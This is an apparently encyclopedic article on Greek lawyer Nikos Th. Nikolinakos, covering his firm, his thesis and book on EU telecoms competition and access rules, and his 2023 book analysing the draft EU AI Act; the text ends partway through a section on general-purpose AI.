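# Nikos Th. Nikolinakos: a Greek lawyer's path from telecoms regulation to EU AI law

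## Education, regulatory work and the Athens law firm

Nikos Th. Nikolinakos is a Greek lawyer and legal author. He is the managing partner of Nikolinakos & Partners, a small Athens firm that works mainly in telecommunications, media and technology (TMT). His 2001 doctoral thesis and a 2006 book cover competition in European telecommunications, written when the old state monopolies were losing their protection. His books of 2023 and 2024 are about artificial intelligence (AI). One covers the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI systems, which was still a proposal when he wrote it, and the other covers who should pay when an AI system causes harm.

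Most of the facts about his career come from short biographies that he, his firm or his publisher supplied. The biographies agree, but they share whole sentences, so their agreement confirms very little. Some of the other facts come from directories of lawyers and the front pages of his own works.

### Athens and Edinburgh

The fullest biography of Nikolinakos is *Nikos Th Nikolinakos*, his entry in The Legal 500, a directory of law firms. He earned a law degree at the University of Athens, and a master's in law and a PhD at the University of Edinburgh. The title page of his thesis, *EU Competition Law and Sector-specific Regulation in the Converging Communications Industry* (2001), is dated July 2001, but Edinburgh's online archive catalogues the same work as Nikolinakos (2004).

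He had already published much of the material by then. In the thesis he listed eleven articles that had come out of it since 1999, on subjects from pay-television alliances to the allocation of radio frequencies. Seven appeared in the *European Competition Law Review* and three in the *Computer and Telecommunications Law Review*, for which he has also been the Greek correspondent. He opened the thesis with a line from Hesiod's *Works and Days* about the gods putting sweat in front of excellence, and used it again at the front of his book on the AI Act, *EU Policy and Legal Framework for Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and Related Technologies* (2023).

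### The regulator and the operator

Before founding his firm, Nikolinakos worked for both the Greek telecoms regulator and a company in the industry it oversees. At the regulator, the Hellenic Telecommunications and Post Commission (EETT), he was a senior in-house adviser responsible for competition law and for regulatory policy and compliance. At the company, a large Greek telecoms operator and internet provider, he was general counsel, in charge of legal and regulatory affairs.

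None of the biographies names the operator, dates either post, makes clear which came first or gives the year he founded the firm. The firm must have existed by about 2012, because the directory publisher Chambers and Partners credited it with 14 years of rankings in its *TMT* table for 2025. If the run is unbroken, it began in 2012.

His job at EETT combined competition law and sector-specific regulation, which work in different ways, and the difference matters for everything he has written. Competition law is the general law against cartels, abuse of market power and harmful mergers. It applies in every industry (Smith and Woods, 2018, *Competition Law and Telecommunications*), and authorities mostly enforce it *ex post*, after the conduct has occurred. Merger control is an exception, because the authority reviews a large merger before it goes ahead. Sector-specific regulation covers a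 single industry and works *ex ante*, imposing duties on companies before any of them has done harm.

Around the year 2000, a new telephone company might need the former monopoly's lines to reach its customers. If the monopoly refused, a competition authority could step in only after finding that it was dominant in the market and had abused its dominance. Under the EU telecoms rules of the time, the regulator could require access from the start, and the market-share threshold was lower. Nikolinakos explained in the thesis that a finding of dominance required a share of more than 50%, along with other factors, while a share of more than 25% was enough to presume that an operator had "significant market power". That status brought special duties, including some on prices and accounts that went well beyond what competition law demands.

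Both approaches have drawbacks. Nikolinakos quoted at length from a 1998 European Commission consultation in which companies described them. ITV, the British commercial television network, argued that a start-up shut out of a network may no longer exist by the time a competition case ends. Compensation would not help much either, since nobody can accurately estimate what a business that never got going would have earned. BT, the former British monopoly, argued that detailed rules for one sector could only be "a temporary fix" because they would quickly fall behind the technology and then distort competition. Both companies had a stake in the outcome, but their points are sound and also apply outside telecoms.

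Ex ante and ex post rules both apply to AI. The AI Act is mostly ex ante, because a company must meet its requirements before putting a high-risk system on the market. Liability law is ex post, because a court applies it after someone has been harmed, although the prospect of paying damages also affects how companies behave beforehand.

### Drafting national law, and how the EU makes its own

Most of the EU's telecoms rules were directives, which set a result and leave each member state to pass its own law to achieve it, a step called transposition. A regulation, such as the AI Act, instead applies directly in every member state. Nikolinakos worked on transposing the telecoms directives in Greece and Cyprus. His firm describes him as a senior draftsman "in most aspects" of that work, and also mentions consulting projects for governments, regulators, companies and the European Commission.

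A Greek example of such a statute is Law 3431 of February 2006, published in the Greek Government Gazette as *Περί Ηλεκτρονικών Επικοινωνιών και άλλες διατάξεις* ("On electronic communications and other provisions"). Its first article brings five EU directives of 2002 into Greek law. The firm names no particular statute, so it is unclear whether he worked on this one.

A proposal must get through the EU's own institutions before there is anything to transpose. The European Commission, the EU's executive, writes the first text and sends it to the European Parliament, which voters elect directly, and to the Council, where ministers from the national governments sit. Both can amend the proposal, and both must approve it. The Parliament adopts its position first. If the Council accepts that position, the proposal becomes law. If not, the Council sends back its own version for a second reading.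 If the two still cannot agree, a committee with equal numbers from each tries one last time to reach an agreement.

In practice, most laws never get that far. Negotiators from all three institutions usually settle the text in closed meetings called trilogues, and the formal votes then confirm the deal. Until then, the Parliament and the Council each work on their own amended draft, so a proposed law can exist in several competing versions for a long time.

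The time the EU takes to pass a law varies a great deal. The bibliography of Nikolinakos's thesis lists a regulation on access to local telephone lines that the Commission proposed in July 2000 and the Parliament and the Council had passed by December. The AI Act took about three years. The Commission dates its AI package to April 2021, and a study for the Parliament, *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework*, dates the Act's adoption to June 2024. Nikolinakos has more than once written at length about laws before they were final. The last part of his thesis concerns telecoms directives that were still proposals, and his 2023 book compares the Commission's, the Council's and the Parliament's versions of the AI Act. An author who writes this early can influence the debate, but the final law may differ from the text he analysed.

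### Nikolinakos & Partners

The firm has three partners and 15 lawyers, according to figures it supplied for its 2026 Chambers and Partners profile, *Nikolinakos & Partners Law Firm*. All three partners have worked for EETT. Dina Kouvelou, who heads the data protection and cybersecurity practice, has had a career much like that of Nikolinakos. She was a senior adviser on competition law and regulatory policy in EETT's legal department and general counsel of a fixed-line operator, according to the author notes to the three partners' practice guide in *TMT 2025* (Nikolinakos, Kouvelou and Spyropoulos, 2025). Alexis Spyropoulos, who heads the administrative law practice, ran EETT's legal department from 2007 to 2015, according to Chambers and Partners.

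The firm now argues cases before EETT, the regulator that once employed its partners. Chambers and Partners singles out the TMT team's litigation and its frequent regulatory and competition proceedings before EETT. In its own text for the Legal 500 page *Nikolinakos & Partners Law Firm*, the firm says its senior lawyers' time in government and regulatory posts helps it understand how competition enforcers make decisions.

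The same page lists the firm's fields, which include telecoms, media, competition law, data protection, cybersecurity, intellectual property, product liability litigation, administrative law and public procurement. In its online platforms practice, the firm defends clients in disputes over content moderation and "algorithmic accountability". Another practice covers AI, robotics and other new technologies, including connected devices. Its lawyers advise companies that develop or use such systems on complying with the AI Act and related rules on product safety, liability, cybersecurity and personal data. Nikolinakos's two AI books cover the same subjects.

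It is hard to judge from outside how much of the firm's work concerns AI. The Legal 500 calls Nikolinakos an expert in "complex competition law and AI proceedings", and an earlier edition of its *Nikolinakos & Partners Law Firm* said that the team often handled compliance for AI and robotics. Chambers and Partners' *Nikos Nikolinakos* (2024) does not mention AI. It describes a lawyer whom major telecoms operators like to hire, and who advises on data protection, telecoms and media law and on the installation of antenna sites. Neither directory describes a particular AI case, so the cautious reading is that this is a telecoms and data protection practice that also does some AI work.

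The firm's client lists are long for its size. The Legal 500's TMT page names Vodafone, Meta, X, Netflix, Airbnb, AT&T and SpaceX among the key clients. The earlier edition lists about forty, including Google, TikTok, Huawei, Baidu, Samsung and Spotify. The lists show that these companies hired the firm, but not for what work or how often. Still, Vodafone is subject to the telecoms rules that Nikolinakos wrote about early in his career, and Meta and Google build AI models that come under the AI Act. Like many practising lawyers who write legal treatises, he advises companies that have to obey the laws he explains in his books, and that alone is not evidence that his writing is slanted.

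Chambers and Partners placed the firm in Band 1, its highest, for TMT in Greece in 2025, along with only one other firm, Karatzas & Partners, and kept it in Band 1 in 2026. Nikolinakos himself was in Band 2 among individual TMT lawyers in 2024. The earlier, undated edition of The Legal 500 put the firm in its top tier for TMT and in the second tier for dispute resolution, competition law and intellectual property. These rankings support a narrower statement than the firm's claim that leading directories have ranked it "#1" for 15 consecutive years. Nikolinakos's speaker biography for the Delphi Economic Forum, a Greek conference on policy and business, makes a similar claim but gives the number as 13.

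An older copy of his Legal 500 profile, *Dr Nikos Th Nikolinakos*, lists him in the "Hall of Fame" for both TMT and competition law and as a "leading individual" in disputes and intellectual property. The Hall of Fame is for lawyers whom their peers have long recognised.

The Legal 500 and Chambers and Partners both base their rankings on research that includes the views of clients and other lawyers, and both print anonymous praise. The praise is weaker evidence than the rankings. Nearly the same sentence, calling Nikolinakos an excellent strategist who is "detail-oriented" and strong in legal analysis, appears in both directories, so it should not count as two independent opinions.

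### Teaching

Nikolinakos has taught in Athens at the AIT Center (Athens Information Technology), which offers research and postgraduate training, and at the National Technical University of Athens (NTUA), an engineering university. His biography on The Legal 500 lists only one book, the 2006 telecoms book, and gives his subjects as communications law and regulation, intellectual property and competition law. In the 2025 practice guide, Nikolinakos and colleagues add data protection, cybersecurity and "emerging digital technologies" to the list.

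Nikolinakos gave two affiliations in the front matter of the 2023 book, his law firm and NETMODE Lab, a computer networks laboratory at NTUA. He has also addressed business audiences. The Delphi Economic Forum programme lists him in a half-hour session on companies' cybersecurity and AI obligations, focusing on two recent EU laws: NIS2, which sets security duties for essential services and other important sectors, and DORA, which does the same for finance.

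## The 2001 thesis and the 2006 book on telecoms competition

When European governments opened their telephone markets to competition in the 1990s, new companies depended on networks that the former state monopolies still owned. Building a second network was hardly feasible. In his thesis, Nikolinakos quoted Herbert Ungerer, a European Commission competition official, who valued the former monopolies' fixed networks at 200 to 300 billion euros. The former monopolies also started with all the customers, large stocks of telephone numbers and radio frequencies, and years of market data their rivals could not see.

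Nikolinakos asked how far the law should make such a company share its network, and which kind of law should do it. He concluded that Europe needed both competition law and sector-specific rules until real competition arrived, but that the sector rules should be much lighter than they were. He treated the telecoms directives that became law in 2002 as proposals, so the text dates from 2001, not 2004 as Edinburgh's catalogue says.

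### The weak case for a single network

Governments had a respectable economic reason for allowing only one network. Laying cable along a street is expensive, but connecting one more house to it is cheap, so one company may serve everybody at a lower cost than two could. Economists call this a natural monopoly. In 1986 Gregory Mankiw and Michael Whinston added another objection to free entry. A new firm earns part of its profit by taking customers from existing firms, so entry can be profitable for the newcomer but wasteful for society.

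Nikolinakos thought people had stretched the natural-monopoly argument too far. He cited a 1992 study by Richard Shin and John Ying, who found that American local telephone companies were not natural monopolies and that breaking them up would probably save money. He also noted that large companies could already bypass the local exchange by microwave radio, and he cited the American scholar J. G. Sidak's 1993 prediction that households would be buying local telephone service from cable and mobile companies by the turn of the century.

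This evidence is a bit thin. Nikolinakos himself noted that another study of the American Bell system had reached the opposite result. Sidak's prediction had also not come true in Europe, where, by Nikolinakos's account, the incumbents still had more than 90% of the market. But his conclusion does not depend on strong evidence. If nobody can afford to copy the local network yet, that is a reason to make its owner share it, but not to forbid others from trying to build their own.

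He also gave a British example of the effects of restricting entry. In 1983 the UK government promised that for seven years only BT and one newcomer, Mercury, could run networks, so that Mercury would have time to grow. Nikolinakos concluded that BT gained most, because the ban also protected it from further entrants and gave it years to adjust.

### When refusing access is an abuse

Article 82 of the EC Treaty, now Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, prohibits dominant companies from abusing their position. It does not expressly require them to share their networks, so Nikolinakos studied the cases to determine when refusing to share counts as abuse.

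In *Commercial Solvents* (1974), the world's only supplier of a chemical decided to make a drug itself, so it cut off an Italian company that made the same drug. The European Court of Justice called this an abuse. In *United Brands* (1978), the Court accepted that a dominant firm may defend its commercial interests, but only by proportionate means. In *Magill* (1995), broadcasters in Britain and Ireland refused to let a publisher print their weekly listings in a single guide. A copyright owner can normally refuse a licence, but this refusal had no justification, kept a product that viewers wanted off the market, and reserved the business of weekly guides for the broadcasters.

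The Commission went further and developed the idea of an essential facility, which it defined as one "without access to which competitors cannot provide services to their customers". Its early cases were about ports and airlines. The duty to share could be temporary. The Commission made Aer Lingus cooperate with British Midland on tickets valid for both airlines, but only for two years, which it thought long enough for the newcomer to establish itself.

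In a 1998 notice on telecoms access, the Commission set out five conditions for ordering a company to open its facility:

- Competitors need the facility and cannot reasonably replicate it.
- It has enough capacity.
- The owner is failing to meet demand, blocking a new product or impeding competition.
- The company asking for access will pay a reasonable and non-discriminatory price.
- The owner has no objective justification for refusing.

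Nikolinakos supported the doctrine, especially because the Commission had chosen not to split the incumbents into separate network and service companies. An incumbent that sells services over its own network has an obvious reason to keep rivals off it. But he thought both the Court and the Commission were too quick to treat harm to a competitor as harm to consumers. If several companies already compete well to sell a service, forcing the network owner to admit another may do little for customers. It also discourages companies from building rival networks, since they may have to share them.

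He therefore wanted to add a condition that the owner should have to share only if it also competes in the market that depends on the facility, and if competition there is weak or a refusal would seriously damage it. This is a sensible limit, though he criticised the notice a little too harshly, since its condition about impeding competition partly overlaps with his.

He also found a gap in the drafting, which he attributed to a mistake. An owner that had given access to an outside company could not favour its own business over other users, but the same duty did not clearly apply to an owner that had given access only to its own business, even though this was the more worrying case.

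### From a port to a set-top box

By 2000 the access problem also affected television. Telephone, broadcasting and computer networks were going digital, so each could carry much the same services, a process known as convergence. Households needed a set-top box to watch digital pay-TV, and the operators that controlled the boxes also sold their own channels.

Three parts of a set-top box could keep a rival out. The conditional access system unscrambles programmes for people who have paid. The electronic programme guide shows viewers what is on. The application programming interface (API) connects the box's operating system to other software, and a broadcaster needs its technical details to make interactive services that work on the box.

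Nikolinakos discussed ports and boxes in different chapters, but the reasoning in one port case, *Sea Containers v. Stena Sealink* (1993), applies quite easily to boxes. Stena Sealink owned the Welsh port of Holyhead and ran ferries from it to Ireland. Sea Containers wanted to run ferries from there too and complained that it could not get access on reasonable terms. The Commission agreed that this was an abuse.

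| Step in the test | Holyhead | Set-top box |
|---|---|---|
| Does the owner compete with the company seeking access? | Yes. Stena Sealink ran its own ferries. | Yes. The pay-TV operator sells its own channels. |
| Is there another way to reach customers? | Not a good one. The route carried 50 to 60% of traffic between the UK and Ireland, and sailing from Dublin to Liverpool took twice as long. | In part. Cable, satellite and terrestrial platforms exist, but they use different technology and few households want a second box. |
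| Could the rival build its own? | No. A new port was uneconomic or physically unrealistic. | Perhaps, with a very large and risky investment. |
| How can the owner shut the rival out? | By refusing access or offering worse terms than its own ferries get. | By withholding API details, giving the rival a poor place in the programme guide or charging it more. |

So far the box looks much like the port, and Nikolinakos wrote that newcomers could not do without access to existing boxes. He then turned to *Oscar Bronner* (1998), in which the Court of Justice took a much stricter approach.

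Bronner published *Der Standard*, a newspaper with 3.6% of the Austrian daily market. He wanted to use Mediaprint's early-morning delivery service, the only nationwide one in the country. Mediaprint's two papers reached 71% of newspaper readers. The Court ruled against him because post, shops and kiosks were acceptable alternatives, even if less convenient, and nothing made it impossible or unreasonably difficult for other publishers to set up their own service, alone or together. It was not enough that Bronner's own paper was too small to support one.

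A set-top box probably fails this test, because a channel shut out of a satellite operator's box may still reach viewers by cable or through an aerial. Nikolinakos accepted this and concluded that "most of the digital gateways cannot qualify as 'essential facilities'".

That is hard to reconcile with his earlier claim that newcomers needed the boxes. If they can reach viewers in other ways, it is less clear why a regulator should step in. The most plausible reading is that he thought the *Bronner* test was so strict that a refusal could do real damage without meeting it. He also thought that gateways mattered for media pluralism and viewers' choice, which competition law alone does not protect.

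A 1995 directive on television standards already required operators to offer conditional access services to all broadcasters on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, though they could keep their own technology. It did not cover programme guides or APIs. Nikolinakos favoured a new directive covering networks and gateways together, so that legislators would not have to add each new device to a list.

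### Two kinds of law, for a time

The same reasoning applied to telecoms in general. Competition law adapts easily to new technology. But besides the delays ITV had complained about, the Court had still not produced a clear line of judgments on telecoms access by 2001, so investors could not be sure what the law required. Competition law also does not guarantee affordable telephone service in remote places or protect children from unsuitable programmes.

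The sector rules of the time were too narrow because they opened public telephone networks to rivals but did not cover access agreements between private networks and service providers, or services such as internet telephony. Nikolinakos wanted a single set of rules for all networks, whatever their technology, and separate rules for the content they carried. He recognised that extending telephone rules to cable, broadcasting and the internet would increase regulation just when the Commission had promised to reduce it. He therefore proposed replacing most of the detailed duties with general principles and withdrawing regulation as competition grew.

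Regulators also had to decide which companies to regulate. In 1999 the Commission proposed two thresholds. Dominant companies would have the heaviest duties, while those with significant market power, still presumed at a 25% market share, would mainly have to negotiate access. Many of the companies and regulators it consulted disliked this. Vodafone expected firms in a fast-moving market to keep rising above and falling below 25%. The BBC pointed out that a company with 24% one year might have 60% the next. Oftel, the British regulator, said that powerful companies would have no incentive to reach a deal.

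The Commission dropped the plan and redefined significant market power to match dominance in competition law. Nikolinakos strongly approved, because he thought this made the rules more flexible. But the new definition weakened one of his own arguments for sector rules, which was that they covered companies that were not dominant. They now largely did not. The main advantage left was that a regulator could still act before anyone had committed an abuse.

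In his general conclusions he expected sector rules on competition to end once markets were truly competitive, and rules with social aims to stay, but he gave no date. The Commission's list of telecoms markets that may need regulation in advance shrank from 18 in 2003 to two in 2020, so he was right about the direction, though the transition has been long.

### What the 2006 book added

The thesis became the basis of a 720-page book, *EU Competition Law and Regulation in the Converging Telecommunications, Media and IT Sectors* (2006). Its chapter on access keeps most of the thesis's headings and adds a section on later judgments. The book also includes more of his articles. Three of the eleven he listed in 2001 had no chapter or section of their own in the thesis, but the book has sections on their subjects: online content, companies that owned both telephone and cable networks, and the opening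 of local telephone lines to rivals.

A new chapter covers other ways to abuse a dominant position, including excessive prices, discriminatory discounts, predation (selling at a loss to drive out a rival) and tying (making customers buy one product to get another). This fills a gap, because an owner that has to let rivals use its network can still hurt them through its prices.

The book explains the telecoms directives of 2002 in their final form. Nikolinakos added chapters on universal service, customers' rights and data protection, including a proposal to make companies retain records of communications. Another long chapter is a practical guide to market analysis. A national regulator defines a market, checks whether any company has significant market power in it, and then chooses remedies. Verheyden and Desmedt (2009) explained in *Article 82 Guidelines* that the Commission can comment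 on the regulator's market definition and analysis and may veto them.

The last two chapters differ most from the thesis. One covers content regulation, from television advertising to the protection of minors online. The other compares two ways of opening an incumbent's broadband network to rivals. With local loop unbundling, a rival rents the line into the customer's home and installs its own equipment at the exchange. With bitstream access, the rival buys a ready-made broadband connection from the incumbent and has less control over the service.

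According to the abstract of Nikolinakos (2006), market failure in telecoms results from incumbents shutting out competitors and from the difficulty of regulating converging industries. The proposed remedy is again a mixture of competition law and targeted regulation. The abstract also describes the book as a "landmark volume", a phrase typical of publishers' marketing. Independent scholarly reviews are hard to find, so later events are a better test of the argument.

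### Access after the thesis

The record of the next few years mostly supports him. Verheyden and Desmedt, two competition lawyers in Brussels, described how the Commission first tried to open local telephone lines through guidance and a merger condition. This was too slow, and the EU passed a regulation in 2000. Much the same happened with mobile roaming. The Commission investigated British and German operators for four years before bringing formal charges. It closed the cases in 2007 without establishing an abuse, after the EU had decided to regulate roaming prices directly. Competition law worked better for leased lines, which are dedicated connections rented by businesses and other operators. The Commission opened five cases in 2000, one of them about Greece, and closed them after significant price cuts.

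Competition law remained useful after the regulators had intervened. Verheyden and Desmedt recounted that the Commission condemned Deutsche Telekom in 2003 and Telefónica in 2007 for margin squeezes, fining Telefónica more than €151 million. In a margin squeeze, an incumbent leaves so little room between its wholesale price to rivals and its own retail price that the rivals cannot compete profitably.

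*Slovak Telekom* raised a harder question about how the two kinds of law fit together. The company's local network covered more than 75% of Slovak households, and the telecoms rules already obliged it to let rivals in. The Commission found that it had withheld information rivals needed, imposed unfair terms on them and squeezed their margins. Slovak Telekom argued that this was an indirect refusal of access, so the Commission needed to meet the strict *Bronner* test. Dominant companies often try this defence, according to Lexxion's competition law blog post *Lithuanian Railways and Slovak Telecom*.

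The General Court, the EU's lower court, rejected the defence because the legislation had already settled that rivals should have access. Advocate General Saugmandsgaard Øe, who advised the Court of Justice on the appeal, reached the same result for a different reason. He thought *Bronner* applied only to outright refusals, whether or not a regulatory duty existed, because forcing a company to share its property intrudes more than controlling the terms on which it shares.

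The Court of Justice dismissed the appeal in March 2021, largely following the Advocate General. It held that *Bronner* did not apply where a company gave access on unfair terms. The regulatory duty was still relevant because it meant that Slovak Telekom could not, and did not, refuse access. But the duty alone did not prove an abuse, so the Commission still had to show one.

This fits Nikolinakos's view that regulation and competition law should work together. He expected regulation to cover cases that competition law could not reach in time, but in *Slovak Telekom* it also made the competition case easier, because the company could no longer claim the freedom to refuse access that *Bronner* protects. The US Supreme Court took a different approach in *Trinko* (2004), treating an existing regulatory duty to share a telephone network as a reason not to apply antitrust law. This avoids punishing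 a company under two systems for the same conduct, but leaves rivals dependent on how well the regulator does its job.

The courts have narrowed *Bronner* in other ways. Lithuania's state railway tore up a stretch of track to Latvia after its customer Orlen, an oil refiner, considered using the Latvian railway instead. The General Court again relied on the existing legal duty to give access, as Lexxion reported. In 2023 the Court of Justice upheld the finding of abuse because it considered destroying infrastructure different from refusing to share it.

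In 2025 the Court ruled on a platform much closer to a set-top box: Android Auto, Google's system for using phone apps on a car's screen. Google had refused to let an app for charging electric cars work on it. The Court held that such a refusal can be an abuse even if the app could survive without the platform, provided that Google had not developed the platform solely for its own use. After that ruling, a pay-TV operator that had designed its box to carry other companies' channels would probably find it harder to rely on *Bronner*, and Nikolinakos's conclusion that most gateways fall outside the essential facilities doctrine would matter much less.

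## The 2023 book on the proposed AI Act

Nikolinakos published his next long work, *EU Policy and Legal Framework for Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and Related Technologies*, seventeen years after the telecoms book. It has 741 pages, and chapter 8, on the proposed AI Act, takes up more than half of them. The other seven chapters explain how the EU came to propose such a law. Some catalogues list only seven chapters because they leave out the introduction and renumber the rest.

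Springer released the e-book on 6 July 2023, but its coverage ends earlier. According to the publisher's description, Nikolinakos follows the Council's drafts up to the one adopted on 6 December 2022, then examines amendments from the Parliament's committees and political groups to work out the Parliament's likely position. The Parliament's negotiators were still circulating new compromise texts in late February 2023, according to *Co-rapporteurs circulate latest AI Act compromises* (2023), a news item from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The Parliament voted on 14 June, three weeks before the book came out.

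The description also contains the clearest statement of his own view, that AI needs a legal framework that promotes innovation and investment and addresses the risks of certain uses. Almost everyone in the debate, from software companies to consumer groups, could have agreed with that, so it doesn't show very precisely where he stands. No journal seems to have reviewed the book.

### From robots to a White Paper

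Part I starts in February 2017, when the Parliament passed a resolution asking the Commission to propose rules on robots, including rules on civil liability. The Commission published a strategy in 2018, agreed a plan with the member states to coordinate their work on AI, and turned to voluntary guidelines. It proposed a general law on AI four years after the resolution.

Smuha and Yeung, in *The European Union's AI Act*, explain this caution. Europe was well behind the United States and China, and industry warned that regulation would put it further behind. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, had also only just taken effect, and calling it out of date already would have been awkward. But the public was losing trust in technology companies, especially after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over political advertising on Facebook. The Commission therefore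 asked 52 experts, about half of them from industry, to write ethics guidelines based on "European values". Yeung was one of the experts and Smuha coordinated the group until July 2019, so they know this history firsthand but also have a stake in what became of the group's advice.

The guidelines came out in April 2019 and are the subject of Part II. They start from four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability (people should be able to find out how a system reaches its decisions). Nikolinakos gives these about forty pages. The experts then turned the principles into seven more practical requirements:

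- human control over the system
- safety, reliability and resistance to attack
- respect for privacy, and data of good quality
- decisions that people can trace and explain
- fair treatment and access for everyone
- care for society and the environment
- audits, and redress when something goes wrong

The book's hundred pages on voluntary guidelines are warranted because much of the AI Act grew out of them. Human oversight, robustness, data governance and transparency became legal requirements for high-risk systems, but societal and environmental well-being did not. The adopted Act mentions all seven of the guidelines' principles in its preamble, but only as "non-binding" principles, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 27* shows.

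Part III covers 2020, when the EU moved from guidelines to legislation. In June 2019 the same experts had recommended new legal safeguards, and a few weeks later Ursula von der Leyen, the incoming Commission president, promised a law. The Commission's White Paper of February 2020 divided AI into just two groups, high-risk and everything else, and proposed new duties only for the first. An application would generally count as high-risk only if both the sector and the particular use were risky, but the Commission wanted to treat recruitment as high-risk in every case.

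The European Parliament wanted something broader, and its *Report with recommendations to the Commission on a framework of ethical aspects* (2020) led to a resolution that October with a complete draft regulation attached. Chapter 6 of the book covers that draft, including its rules on gender equality, environmental sustainability and redress, and its European certificate of ethical compliance. The draft had no legal force, since the Parliament cannot propose EU laws, but it was an early sign of what the Parliament would ask for once negotiations began.

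### Four levels of risk

The Commission's April 2021 proposal replaced the White Paper's two groups with the four levels that the Act still uses. The Council of the European Union's *Artificial intelligence act* gives examples of each. Spam filters and video games pose minimal risk and are subject to no special requirements. Chatbots and systems that generate content pose limited risk, and the main requirement is to make clear to people that they are dealing with AI or looking at something it produced. Recruitment, lending and medical diagnosis are among the high-risk uses. A few practices, such as social scoring, pose an unacceptable risk and are therefore illegal.

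The list of banned practices has grown from four in the proposal to eight in the adopted Act and ten after an amendment in 2026. The original four were manipulating people subliminally, exploiting vulnerable groups, social scoring by public authorities, and live biometric identification by police in public places, such as comparing the faces in a street with a list of suspects. The book's section on bans spends about 27 pages on live identification, far more than on any other practice.

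The Act treats a system as high-risk if it is part of a product that already needs an outside safety check, such as many medical devices, or if it is intended for a use on the Act's own list, which covers areas such as education, employment, policing and migration. The first group fits easily into EU product safety law, on which the Commission modelled the Act. The second fits less well, because unfair treatment of a job applicant is harder to measure than the danger from a faulty lift, which an engineer can test for. Smuha and Yeung object to the whole model for this reason, arguing that it treats AI like a toy or a measuring instrument and leaves out the institution that uses it.

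### Software that ranks job applicants

Software that reads CVs, scores the applicants and shows an employer the best twenty is on the high-risk list. The adopted Act lets a company argue that a listed system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does a narrow clerical task. A company selling this CV software could not use that argument, because a listed system that profiles people always counts as high-risk.

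Section 8.7 of the book covers the seven requirements such a system must meet. The company must first look for foreseeable risks. It might find that the software marks down people with gaps in their careers, which would hurt mothers more than most people. It then has to reduce that risk, test the software and keep watching for problems after the sale.

The data rules require the company to use relevant and sufficiently representative training data and to examine them for bias. If it trained its software on ten years of hiring decisions by firms that mostly chose men, the software may learn to favour men. The Commission first wanted the data to be complete and free of errors, but no real collection of CVs meets that standard. The Council softened the requirement by adding "to the best extent possible", and the adopted Act keeps this qualification.

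To check whether the software disadvantages an ethnic minority, the company may need to know applicants' ethnicity, which is sensitive information that data protection law normally forbids it to process. The Act makes an exception if no other data, including synthetic data, would be enough, and the company must delete the information once it has corrected the bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act to extend the exception to employers that use such software and to systems that are not high-risk.

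The company also has to write technical documentation, build in automatic logs and give the employer instructions that explain the software's limits. It must make the software suitably accurate and secure, and design it so that a recruiter can understand and overrule the ranking. I doubt that human oversight will do much here, because a recruiter with 800 applications has little reason to look past the first twenty names. The Act addresses people's tendency to rely too much on machines mainly by making staff aware of it.

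Section 8.9 explains who has to do all this. Most of the work falls on the company that made the software, which the Act calls the provider. It runs a quality management system, checks its own compliance, signs a declaration and registers the software in an EU database. No outside body has to approve the software before it goes on sale. Smuha and Yeung mainly complain that the Act leaves such tasks to providers without enough oversight. Their complaint is fair in this example, because the company itself decides whether its data are representative enough and loses money if they aren't. An authority can still investigate later, and the fine for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

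The employer has fewer duties. It must follow the instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight, keep the logs for at least six months and tell both applicants and workers' representatives that it is using the software. A rejected applicant can ask the employer to explain what part the software played. The 2021 proposal did not include this right or any other for people affected by AI systems.

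These roles can change. If an employer tells a general-purpose chatbot to rank CVs instead of buying recruitment software, it has given the chatbot a high-risk purpose and takes on all the duties of a provider. Under the 2026 regulation, the chatbot's maker must then help the employer, including by providing technical documentation, information about known failures and access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use might be enough. The employer could then hardly meet its duties, and it would be more sensible to buy recruitment software.

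Section 8.9.1 of the book discusses how to divide duties along this supply chain. Its heading refers to the "need to reflect the complexity of the AI ecosystem" in the balance of obligations. This suggests that Nikolinakos, like many people at the time, thought the Commission's division between providers and users was too simple. However, a heading is weak evidence of his views, and this one does not specify who should have which duties.

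### What changed after December 2022

The final negotiations ended on 9 December 2023, a year and three days after the Council adopted the last text the book compares. The result was close to the Council's position on several points, and on others the Parliament got at least part of what it wanted.

| Issue | Council, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 | Adopted Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting who will commit a crime | High-risk | Banned in most forms | Banned if based only on profiling or personality traits |
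| Live biometric identification by police in public | Banned, with exceptions | Banned outright | Banned, with exceptions |
| Assessing effects on fundamental rights before use | No general duty | Duty for nearly all high-risk systems | Duty for public bodies and some private ones |
| Complaints | To an authority | To an authority, plus a right to an explanation | To an authority, plus a right to an explanation |
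| General-purpose AI | High-risk rules, after a further Commission act | New duties for the underlying models | A separate chapter |

Four headings in chapter 8 contain a question mark. They concern predictive policing, environmental and societal harm, complaints to the authorities, and real-world testing of high-risk systems. These questions were open when Nikolinakos was writing, and the headings do not show which answers he preferred.

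The Act now allows complaints and, under certain conditions, real-world tests. Its ban on predictive policing is narrower than official summaries suggest. The Council's page simply lists the practice as banned, but police may still use software to predict where burglaries will happen. They may also use it to support a human assessment of a suspect if that assessment already rests on facts linked to a crime.

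The environment did worst of the four. In an opinion for the European Parliament (2022), the environment committee's rapporteur proposed protecting the environment throughout the Act, alongside health, safety and fundamental rights. An AI system that could do major environmental damage would then have counted as high-risk. Smuha (2021) also argued in *Beyond the individual* that AI can harm society even when no single person has strong grounds for complaint, and that environmental law offers useful models for addressing such harm.

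Most of this did not get into the final rules. The list of high-risk uses has no category for environmental damage. According to the preamble, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the right to environmental protection should count when assessing how severe a harm is. But a preamble only helps to interpret the rules and creates no duties of its own.

In his heading on this subject, Nikolinakos also mentions "the principle of beneficence", the idea that AI should do good as well as avoid harm. Beneficence was among the principles of AI4People, an earlier ethics project that he discusses in chapter 3, but the Commission's experts did not include it in their final four. He may have thought the Act should require more than preventing harm. Beneficence would be hard to write into a law that relies on product safety checks, because an inspector can test whether a product is dangerous much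 more easily than whether it benefits society.

### Four pages on general-purpose AI

The largest gap between the book and the adopted Act concerns general-purpose AI, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The book covers it in about four pages, which was reasonable in 2022 because the Commission had built its proposal around systems with a particular purpose and the Council had added only modest provisions on general-purpose ones.

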